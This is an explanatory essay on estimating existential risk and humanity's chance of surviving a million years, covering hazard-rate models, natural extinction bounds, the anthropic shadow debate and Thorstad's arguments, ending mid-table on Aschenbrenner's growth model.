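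In his main model, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and the value of civilization grows roughly with the cube of time. The integral of t³ exp(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴, so a rate ten times lower can make the benefit of reducing existential risk 10,000 times larger. Reducing existential risk is better than public health if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or 1.3% per century, and 47 million times better if r is one in a million a year. If humanity never leaves the solar system, r must be below about 1 in 800,000 per century for reducing existential risk to be better.

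Tarsney thinks r is probably below 1 in 100 a year but sees no clear reason to rule out a rate as low as 1 in 10²⁰. So he asks how little credence in a low rate would be enough to favor spending on existential risk over public health. He assigns a probability of only 1 in 1,000 to space settlement and, if it happens, 1 in 1,000 to a rate of one in a million a year or less. Under these assumptions, spending on existential risk is still at least 47 times better than spending on public health. He also observes that uncertainty about a constant rate makes the effective rate decline over time, for the reason Weitzman gave.

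This conclusion is about expected value, not about whether humanity is likely to survive. A one in a million chance of a vast future can dominate an expected value while making almost no difference to the odds of survival. Tarsney himself worries that the case for focusing on the far future may rest on "minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs". His calculation also assumes that $1 million buys the same improvement in near-term survival whatever the later hazard rate turns out to be. That is reasonable if the dangers of the next thousand years are unlike the ones that follow, but less so if civilizations that are in danger now tend to remain in danger.

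### Uncertainty about the shape of the hazard

Most of these models assume a constant hazard rate of unknown size. How the rate changes over time is also uncertain, and can matter more than its size. In a 2026 analysis, Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the probability that civilization collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years, using three structures for the hazard. The first was a time of perils model. The second had civilization moving at random between states, with several competing ways to fail. In the third, the hazard depended on how technological capability and governance developed.

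The median estimates ranged from about 1%, for a case labelled "post-alignment", to about 49%, for a version of the model based on capability and governance. Spread evenly over ten centuries, these figures correspond to risks of 0.1% and 6.5% per century. The range was wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes it almost entirely to the choice of model structure. But some of the variation may arise because the models estimate different things. If the "post-alignment" figure is for a world where people have already made advanced AI safe, it leaves out what Ord considers the largest danger.

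The available data did little to narrow the range. Only the natural background risk could be estimated from observation, using how long humanity has already survived. For the rest, Sepulveda-Jimenez used forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. But extinction is not the same as unrecoverable collapse, and no one knows the right way to convert the probability of one into the probability of the other. Once the analysis allowed for this, the forecasts changed the estimates little. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that any single figure for long-term existential risk mostly reflects the modeller's structural assumptions and is not a measurement.

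## What survival so far shows about the background risk

Among existential risks, only natural ones have a long record. Humans have survived asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and epidemics for hundreds of thousands of years, which would be very unlikely if the natural risk of extinction were high. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated how high that risk could plausibly be.

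"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" estimates how high the natural extinction rate could be using only the length of time humans have survived. That length of time reflects every natural danger at once, whereas a list of known dangers might leave some out. The paper assumes a constant extinction rate, which is a good approximation for many groups of animals. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, for example, humans would have had only about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years.

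Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared each possible rate with a very low one, 1 in 100 million per year, at which survival would have been almost certain. Their moderate bound is the rate that makes the record a tenth as probable as this baseline does. Their strict bound makes it a millionth as probable. For a record of 200,000 years, roughly the age of anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia, the bounds are 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 per year. Earlier starting points give lower bounds, shown here per century:

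| Start of the record | Years survived | Moderate bound | Strict bound | Chance of lasting a million years at the moderate bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 430 | 2% |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,400 | 32% |

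None of these bounds is as low as 1 in 100,000 per century, the highest risk that would allow a 90% chance of lasting a million years. The true natural risk may well be that low, but the record is too short to show it. The moderate bound would fall that low only after about 22 million years of survival. The two-million-year record supports a 90% chance of surviving natural dangers for only about 90,000 years.

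Confidence that the risk is below a moderate bound also depends on how likely the different rates seemed beforehand, so the bound alone doesn't justify 90% confidence. The T/(T + t) rule, which assumes particular prior likelihoods for those rates, gives a two in three chance of surviving another million years after a two-million-year record.

### Other species

The longest survival record is for the genus *Homo*, but several of its species died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore checked their bounds against the lifespans of species. After a correction for gaps in the fossil record, the median lifespan of hominin species (humans and their extinct close relatives) is about 970,000 years. At a constant rate, that implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 14,000 per century and a 49% chance of lasting a million years. Our own lineage probably caused some of these extinctions, so the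 natural risk may have been lower.

For mammals, the estimates they cite range from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. A species would have a 17% chance of lasting a million years at the highest rate and a 98% chance at the lowest. Only the lowest estimate fits within the budget, and other researchers have criticised the method behind it. Humans should do better than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. But a civilization that remained as exposed to nature as most mammals could not count on lasting a million years.

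### Observer selection

A species that still exists to study the geological record cannot find its own extinction there. In *Anthropic shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who rely on past frequencies will therefore underestimate the rate of catastrophes that destroy observers. The "shadow" refers to the histories that left no one to study them.

In their main example, each period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity survives one eruption in ten. Out of 100 worlds that enter a period, 50 have no eruption and another 5 survive one. An eruption therefore occurred in 5 of the 55 surviving worlds, or 1 in 11, while the true rate of 1 in 2 is 5.5 times as high.

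Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their result. They modelled in four ways how long humans took to become capable of studying their own past. If that step had a constant probability of happening at any time, the bias is small. However slow the step, the strict bound for the 200,000-year record rises by only about a fifth, and the moderate bound less than doubles. The bias stays small because the few species that survive a high extinction rate long enough to become observers usually do so early, and so have a short history behind them.

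The bias is severe only if observers almost never appear early. If humans needed exactly 200,000 years to become observers, every human observer would see a survival record at least that long, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed delay implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing seems to have varied a great deal.

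Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that no correction is needed. In the volcano example, suppose survivors look back on 11 periods and find one eruption. Among survivors, that record is about four times as likely if the true rate is 50% as if it is 1 in 11, which is the effect behind the anthropic shadow. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate. Combining the two ratios favours the lower rate by about 70 to 1. In a long enough record, the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one.

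Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from safety. She could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone, so survivorship does not bias her evidence, and she would infer low risk from Earth's long survival. A person on Earth who knows the same history has no reason to reach a different estimate. Applying this reasoning to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model restores their original bounds.

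*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, makes the same point with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player who keeps the same gun for a second round has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Yet someone who thinks that surviving the first shot is uninformative should be willing to switch.

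The dispute isn't entirely settled. Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people exist, and he expects some philosophers to disagree. According to the essay, the shadow returns if there are many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that the choice of comparison group does not affect substantive conclusions if the group is large enough, which counts against relying on such a narrow one. Even Turchin (2022), who defends the shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon*, thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, leaving at least millions of years.

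### The natural floor

The frequencies of particular natural catastrophes give a separate check. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected these estimates:

| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 years | 1 in 170 |
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
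| Flood basalt (a vast, long-lasting lava flow) | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Vacuum decay | Over 1 billion years | Below 1 in 10 million |

The first two would probably leave survivors. If all the other events killed everyone, humanity would have about an 81% chance of lasting a million years. Asteroids at least 5 km across account for more than three quarters of the extinction risk, and without them the chance of lasting that long would be 95%.

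Asteroid impacts are also the natural danger that technology could most plausibly remove. According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), astronomers have identified the paths of 95% of asteroids more than 1 km across, and the chance of one that size hitting Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. That is far below the long-run average because no tracked asteroid appears to be on course to hit Earth soon. Lowering the long-run average would require deflecting asteroids, since tracking doesn't change their paths.

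In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that nobody can reliably estimate the chance that deflecting an asteroid would work. The same technology might let someone steer an asteroid towards Earth. This would take many conspirators and very precise aim, so titotal puts the chance of successful misuse at less than 1 in 10,000. Even so, a risk just under that level in every century would be far too high if civilization is to last a million years.

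People can't prevent large eruptions, and at the frequency in the table, about 59 would occur in a million years. The risk would stay within the whole budget only if fewer than about 1 in 560 were fatal. Two million years of survival shows only that the fraction is probably below 1 in 50. Other evidence is more reassuring. The Toba eruption in Indonesia 74,000 years ago was the most severe of the past two million years, yet people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could cause human extinction.

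Flood basalts can last hundreds of thousands of years, which would give a technological civilization time to adapt. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts would do much of their damage by destroying the ozone layer, so shelters and protected food production could help. The Sun will make Earth too hot for animals, probably in about a billion years.

Vacuum decay is different because no defence seems possible. If empty space is not in its lowest energy state, a bubble of a lower-energy state could form and expand at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Nobody would see it coming, and settling other planets would not help much.

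Tegmark and Bostrom (*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, 2005) tried to estimate the maximum rate of catastrophes such as vacuum decay without relying on Earth's survival. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before decay reached their part of the universe. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They compared this date with a model of planet formation and concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years.

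*Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* argues that the method fails for most planet-destroying disasters. If planets face the same constant danger once they exist, a late-forming planet is no more likely to survive for a given time than an early one. For cosmic disasters of this kind, Tegmark and Bostrom's extended paper relies instead on the continued existence of other planets and very old stars. The objection does not apply to vacuum decay, which would also prevent new planets from forming. Thomas thinks the age of the universe is itself good evidence against frequent vacuum decay, and by using it directly he raises the minimum average interval, at 95% confidence, from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years.

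Even a rate of one in a billion years would use only about 1% of the budget for a million-year future. Calculations from particle physics suggest that the real rate is far lower. Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024), in *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, put the rate of vacuum decay at about 10⁻⁸⁷¹ per billion years in a cube of space roughly three billion light-years across. The exponent is uncertain by hundreds, but any value in that range is negligible. The calculation assumes that the Standard Model holds at energies far beyond any experiment. Even under that assumption, whether the vacuum can decay at all depends on the exact mass of the top quark, according to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026).

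A more serious possibility is that advanced technology could trigger vacuum decay. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists about this and received 20 replies. On average, respondents gave a 45.6% probability that the vacuum can decay and, if it can, an 18.8% probability that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay. On the second question, 11 physicists answered 0% and five answered between 90% and 100%. Some of those who answered 0% argued that natural processes would already have triggered decay if that were possible. Other respondents thought a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. The survey has no bearing on the safety of existing accelerators, but it suggests that future technology might increase a natural danger that is now negligible.

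### Human-made risk and the nuclear age

Humanity's long record of survival is evidence only about dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Early humans had no nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so we can't use their survival to estimate the risk from those, or from technologies that nobody has invented yet.

Modern conditions can also make natural dangers worse. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have remained local, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the historical bound doesn't account for the fragility of modern civilization. The bound can still be useful in such cases. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the extinction risk from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 per year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied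 that risk by at least 14, and perhaps by 870.

For nuclear war, the record covers only the 81 years since the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945. Observer selection matters less here, because most nuclear wars would leave people to record them. The same method gives a moderate bound of about 2.8% per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century would be 94%.

The 81 years without nuclear war are evidence against a very high annual risk, but they barely distinguish between lower ones. The chance of going that long without a nuclear war is 44% if the risk is 1% a year and 99% if it is 0.01% a year, so the evidence favours the lower rate by only a little more than two to one. The risk has also changed over time. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500, and relations between nuclear powers have improved and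 worsened several times.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate the risk of human extinction in one year, 1962. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between 1 in 3 and 1 in 2. If one nuclear war in 1,000 causes human extinction, the extinction risk that year was between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 2,000. Both figures are more than four times their highest bound on natural risk and more than 250 times their lowest. But Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement about an exceptional year, and the 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption. Climate scientists still disagree about how much smoke a nuclear war would send into the upper atmosphere, and so about how severe the famine would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats.

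Under the same 1 in 1,000 assumption, a civilization could tolerate about one nuclear war every 10,000 years, even if it faced no other existential risk. It would have to go about 22,000 years without a nuclear war to have even moderate evidence that the rate was that low.

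## Thorstad's argument that risk must fall far and soon

Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six, more than a thousand times his upper limit for all natural risks combined. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that higher risk usually makes reducing it less valuable. If risk stays high, a civilization that avoids catastrophe this century will probably suffer one within the next few, so it gains little. Reducing existential risk has enormous value only if the risk soon falls very far.

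Thorstad's argument is mainly about the value of reducing risk, but his models also show what a long future would require. He uses 20% per century as a typical pessimistic estimate of risk. He also accepts his opponents' usual assumptions, including that people should maximize expected value and that more good lives make the future better.

### The simple model

Thorstad starts with a model of Ord's. Every century has the same value, v, and the same risk, r. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards. A century counts only if civilization gets through it, which makes the expected value of the future

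v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20%, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survivors get the rest of this century's value, v, plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

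fr × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century. If ten billion people are alive, cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size is worth about one year of one person's life.

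### Variations on the model

Equal fractional cuts may be the wrong thing to compare, because going from 20% to 10% is probably harder than going from 2% to 1%. Thorstad therefore also considers cuts of a fixed number of percentage points. If f is now the amount subtracted, the gain is fv/r, so the same cut is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century's value when the risk is 20%, and half a century's value when it is 2%.

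Later centuries might also be worth more than this one, because they have more people or better lives. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, a fractional cut in this century's risk is worth fv/r. If it grows with the square of the number, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². An appendix adds growth with the cube, which might describe a civilization spreading through space in all directions. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth the following number of present-day centuries:

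| Growth in value | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% | Risk of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Fast growth makes cutting risk astronomically valuable, but mostly where risk is already low. The faster the growth, the more a high risk reduces that value. Under quadratic growth, the same cut is about a ten-thousandth as valuable to a civilization at 20% risk as to one at 0.2%.

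If value grows exponentially, the expected value of the future can be infinite even when risk stays at 20% per century. This requires each century to be worth at least 25% more than the one before. Thorstad thinks such growth could not continue indefinitely. Income per person growing at 2.1% a year would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Civilization would also almost certainly be gone within a few dozen centuries, despite the infinite expected value. Growth of 25% per century multiplies value by about 10⁹⁶⁹ over a million years, which offsets the 1 in 10⁹⁶⁹ chance of lasting that long.

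Perhaps people today can lower risk in later centuries too. Removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth N centuries in the simple model. Cutting risk by a fraction f in every century, forever, is worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

If risk starts at 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century. A permanent 90% cut lowers risk to 2% and raises the value of the future from 4 centuries to 49, a gain of 45. Even that extraordinary achievement would leave only about a 1 in 10⁸⁸ chance of lasting a million years. Removing the risk completely and forever would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it.

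### The time of perils model

The remaining way to combine a high risk today with a valuable future is for risk to fall later. In Thorstad's version of the time of perils hypothesis, risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level, q, for good. The safe future that follows is worth v(1 − q)/q. A fractional cut in this century's risk is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q.

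The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the perilous centuries, which is at most fv. The part after it is the benefit in the safe future. The cut in risk adds fr to the chance of surviving this century, and survivors then have a (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ chance of getting through the remaining perilous centuries and reaching the safe future.

If risk is 20% during the perilous period, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth this many centuries:

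| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(A sentence in Thorstad's draft gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and his table both give 16.)

The values are large only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Each additional perilous century multiplies the benefit in the safe future by 0.8, so after 50 of them almost none is left at any of these levels of later risk. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it on every day of a year. The first person should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

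Risk must fall further and sooner to give humanity a good chance of surviving a million years than to make work on reducing it worthwhile. If the risk is 20% in each of the first two centuries, the chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 35,000 with a later risk of 0.1% per century, 24% with 0.01% and 58% with 0.001%. It can't exceed 64%, the chance of surviving the first two centuries. For the chance to be better than even, a perilous period with a 20% risk per century can't last more than three centuries, however safe the world is afterwards. With ten perilous centuries followed by a 0.01% risk per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is still worth almost 27 centuries, although the chance of lasting a million years is only about 4%.

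The time of perils model also removes most of the tension between thinking that present risk is high and thinking that work to reduce it is valuable. If the perilous period lasts N centuries, the benefit in the safe future is greatest when the risk per century, r, equals 1/N, which is 50% for two centuries. Pessimism about this century can therefore strengthen the case for reducing risk, as long as it does not extend to the centuries that follow. Thorstad accepts that the work could have astronomical value if a short time of perils is followed by very low risk. He argues that the usual reasons for expecting this, which are growing wisdom, economic growth and the settlement of space, are too weak, but he leaves AI aside.

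### Small reductions that are really large

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad makes a related point about how people describe reductions in risk. Bostrom considered a future in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, for a total of 10¹⁶ lives. He argued that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives.

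The multiplication is correct, but the reduction has to be in cumulative risk over the whole billion years. If civilization is otherwise doomed, lowering that risk by 1 in 100 million means giving it a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. If risk is constant, this seemingly tiny improvement requires the 100,000-fold reduction described earlier. Thorstad adds that people today can do something about risk in nearby centuries but very little about risk a million centuries from now.

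The size of the required reduction depends on the assumption that risk is constant. A civilization that faced a 20% risk in each of 82 centuries and none afterwards would also have about a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years. If later centuries are going to be safe, a tiny cut in this century's risk produces a nearly equal cut in cumulative risk. Bostrom's figure is reasonable in that case, so the disagreement is again about what happens to risk later.

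Background risk also lowers the estimated value of reducing a single danger. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%, assuming that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years. At the highest risk they considered, 2% per century, the cost is about 13 cents per year of life gained. When Thorstad included a total risk of 20% per century from all sources, the cost rose to $50, or to $250 if the spending helped only in the current century. He puts the cost for good global health programmes at about $100. He also objects that the original estimate treats the danger and the length of the future as independent, when a 2% risk of biological extinction in every century would by itself rule out a million-year future.

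Thorstad then asks how a civilization could keep risk low for so long, which he describes as a problem of coordination between generations. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century, and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, then 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down. Averaging makes the task look slightly harder than it is, because if the present generation survives, its descendants face only their own risks. But the reasons he gives for expecting later generations to fall short don't depend on the averaging. Very low risk may require large sacrifices, and each generation bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, because most of it falls on people not yet born. People are also impatient and only moderately altruistic, and no generation can monitor or punish the ones that come after it.

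### Temporary protection and repeated perils

Thorstad's models use the century as their unit of time, and a reduction in risk lasts either for one century or for all of them. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* (2023), a report for Rethink Priorities, uses years instead and lets risk and value follow any path over time. It considers only extinction.

In its worked example, risk is about 0.22% a year for the first hundred years, or 20% over the century, and 0.01% a year after that. The example assumes the universe ends after 10,000 years. An action that halves the risk for only five years raises the expected length of the future by 28.6 years, from about 5,117 to 5,145, and about 28 of those added years come after the perilous century ends. Five years of partial protection can therefore be quite valuable. But the later risk is still about 1% per century, so this time-of-perils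 scenario offers no realistic prospect of a million-year future.

The report also allows dangerous periods to return. It calls them great filters, and suggests that AI might be the first and that later ones might include the death of the Sun or a meeting with hostile aliens. Muñoz Morán compares several paths of risk using a much smaller action, one that cuts risk by a ten-thousandth of its size for five years. If every year has the same value, the action is worth:

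| Path of risk | Value of the action |
|---|---|
| Constant | 4.4 hours |
| Exponentially falling | 4.6 hours |
| One time of perils | 3.2 days |
| Two dangerous periods | 2.7 days |

Falling risk is hardly better than constant risk here, presumably because the risk declines too slowly to lengthen the future much. A second dangerous period lowers the value by only 18%. But long-run survival depends heavily on the number of such periods. Ten periods with a 20% risk each would leave an 11% chance of surviving them all. A civilization that keeps inventing dangers of that size faces a recurring risk, even if each one is a separate transition.

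Assumptions about how value grows matter even more than assumptions about how risk changes over time. With one time of perils and cubic growth in value, the same action is worth about 54,600 years, some six million times as much as with no growth, even though the chance of survival is the same in both cases.

Muñoz Morán calls the length of time that protection lasts its persistence. Extending protection matters most when it would otherwise be short. If risk and value stay constant, extending the action from 5 years to 50 makes it over nine times as valuable, while extending it from 500 years to 2,000 raises its value by less than half, because civilization is unlikely to survive to benefit from the later years.

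Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions lower risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and because someone else would often have done something similar later. This guess isn't based on data, and some measures, such as a working asteroid defence, might last much longer. If 50 years is roughly right, keeping risk low for a million years would require renewing the protection about 20,000 times.

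### Is a small probability enough?

Nobody knows which of these models describes the real world. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell bases an objection on this uncertainty in *Rule high stakes in, not out*. He argues that a model in which the stakes are extremely high can dominate the expected value even if it deserves only 1% credence.

Suppose, using Thorstad's numbers, that someone is 99% confident that risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and gives 1% credence to two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1 centuries in the first case and 160 in the second. Its expected value is 1.7 centuries, 17 times the value in the simple model. If the later risk were one in 100 million, the 1% credence alone would contribute 16,000 centuries.

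Chappell objected partly to how Thorstad had worded his conclusion. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that pessimism may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. In the later version of the paper, he says only that the arguments for the hypothesis are inconclusive. Chappell replies that neither claim is enough to show that reducing existential risk has low expected value, because Thorstad would have to show that a lasting fall in risk is vanishingly unlikely. Chappell had already argued in *X-risk agnosticism* for dividing credence between worlds where risk is constant and worlds where it falls. He accepts that some claims deserve vanishingly low credence, such as a stranger's promise of an astronomical reward for a small payment, but he doesn't think the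 time of perils hypothesis is one of them.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, puts rough numbers on a similar argument. Suppose there is a 10% chance that civilization could reach a state of almost no risk, and that, if it could, preventing one catastrophe would give it a 10% chance of getting there before something else destroyed it. Preventing that catastrophe is then worth a hundredth of what it would be worth if safety were certain to follow. That hundredfold reduction matters little if the future could contain 10⁵² people, a figure he takes from Bostrom. He thinks advanced AI gives civilization a real chance of reaching a state of almost no risk.

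A commenter on the essay pointed out that this adds a substantial requirement to the usual case for reducing existential risk. One must believe not only that some technologies are dangerous and that the future could be large, but also that technology, used well, could bring the total risk almost to zero. People who doubt that superintelligence is possible may reject this last claim, even if they take engineered pandemics seriously.

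A commenter on Chappell's essay raised a different objection, that anyone who gives 10% credence to a very long future must believe that, in some possible worlds, the risk in distant centuries is extraordinarily small. That can seem as overconfident as giving almost no credence to a time of perils. The commenter then withdrew the objection, because a risk of 1/N in century N never looks absurdly low for a civilization that has already lasted that long, yet it makes the expected length of the future infinite. That is true, but at that risk the chance of lasting a million years, counting from the second century, is only 1 in 10,000.

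### Where the probability comes from

Thorstad answered both critics in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He objects to giving an unsupported claim a probability of 1% or so and relying on the size of the stakes to complete the argument. Anyone can invent unlikely futures with enormous stakes. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would put its probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The countless detailed stories one could tell about the far future can't all be true, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. A claim needs evidence to deserve a higher probability.

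The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that support a very high value for reducing existential risk combine several strong claims: that the risk is 10–20% this century, that it will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and that it will then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. Thorstad does not give a probability for the combination, but he says it isn't obvious that it should be near 1%, or even near 1 in 10⁵ or 1 in 10¹⁵.

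He also warns against relying on small probabilities repeatedly. The same writers often use them to defend assuming a huge future population, or the view that tiny chances of vast benefits should guide our decisions. Six independent claims with a probability of 1% each have a joint probability of one in a trillion. Eight have a joint probability of 1 in 10¹⁶, which is below the threshold of 5 in 10¹⁶ under which the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes ignoring probabilities.

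Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used 1% to illustrate how expected value works and was not offering evidence for the time of perils. He also thought the carols scenario was far less credible than the time of perils.

Chappell is right that a hypothesis can be probably false and still account for most of the expected value, so the 2022 abstract moved too quickly from improbability to a conclusion about expected value. But his point gives no reason to assign the hypothesis a probability of 1% instead of one in a billion. Thorstad is right that the number needs support, but he has not shown that it is tiny. He finds the arguments for a lasting fall in risk inconclusive, which is compatible with a credence of 10% or 30%.

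His list of claims is also a better guide to the value of reducing risk than to the chance of survival, because a long future doesn't require risk to be high now. If today's risk is much lower than Ord thinks, survival is more likely, even though there is less danger to remove. The claims also aren't independent, because whatever made risk fall 10,000-fold might also keep it down. But risk does have to stay low almost "without exception". A single century with a 10% risk would reduce the chance of lasting a million years to 90%, even if every other century were free of risk. To have at least an even chance, a civilization could go through no more than six such centuries out of 10,000, with no risk in the rest.

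The claim that risk will stay high needs evidence too. Humanity's long survival shows that risk was low for most of the past, so a permanently high risk would be as new as a permanently low one. But the claim that risk will stay low is more demanding, because a risk of 20% per century makes catastrophe very likely within about ten centuries, while a safe civilization has to keep its risk down for thousands.

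Expecting civilization to survive requires high confidence that risk will fall, not just a small credence. Suppose risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 1 in 100,000 per century, and that every alternative to this scenario ends in catastrophe within a million years. A million-year future is then more likely than not only for someone more than 86% confident in the scenario.

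## Whether growing wealth, technology and wisdom lower the risk

Anyone who expects risk to fall far enough for a million-year future has to explain why it would. One explanation from economics is that people buy more safety as they grow richer. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, though it doesn't persuade him.

Extra income matters less to richer people, but they have at least as much to lose by dying. Economists use a number called γ (gamma) to measure how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. For someone who consumes C, an extra dollar is worth an amount proportional to C^(−γ). If γ is 2, doubling a person's consumption makes the next dollar worth a quarter as much, and a further 1% of consumption worth half as much. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption alone can make a year of life. Most studies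 of asset prices and labour supply put γ above 1.

A society like this should gradually give up some growth for a better chance of survival. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety" and finds it consistent with the data, including data on health care. Economists have also proposed a Kuznets curve for pollution, in which pollution rises and then falls as a society grows richer. Thorstad accepts that growing wealth may prevent the most extreme global warming in this way, though it may not prevent a great deal of lesser harm.

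### Aschenbrenner's model

Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk in a 2019 draft, before Philip Trammell became his co-author. In his model, one part of the economy produces consumption goods and another produces safety, such as pollution control, treaties against nuclear proliferation and protective equipment for laboratories. The hazard rate is

δₜ = δ × C^ε ÷ H^β,

where C is total consumption, H is total safety output and δ is a constant. The exponent ε sets how strongly consumption raises risk, and β how strongly safety lowers it. His simulation sets ε to 0.4 and β to 0.3. If consumption and safety output both double, the hazard then rises by about 7%. To keep the hazard steady while consumption doubles, safety output has to grow about two and a half times.

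Long-run survival depends on these exponents, on γ and on whether society changes the share of its resources that it spends on safety:

| Effect of consumption compared with safety | Fixed share on safety | Best share, γ above 1 | Best share, γ of 1 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
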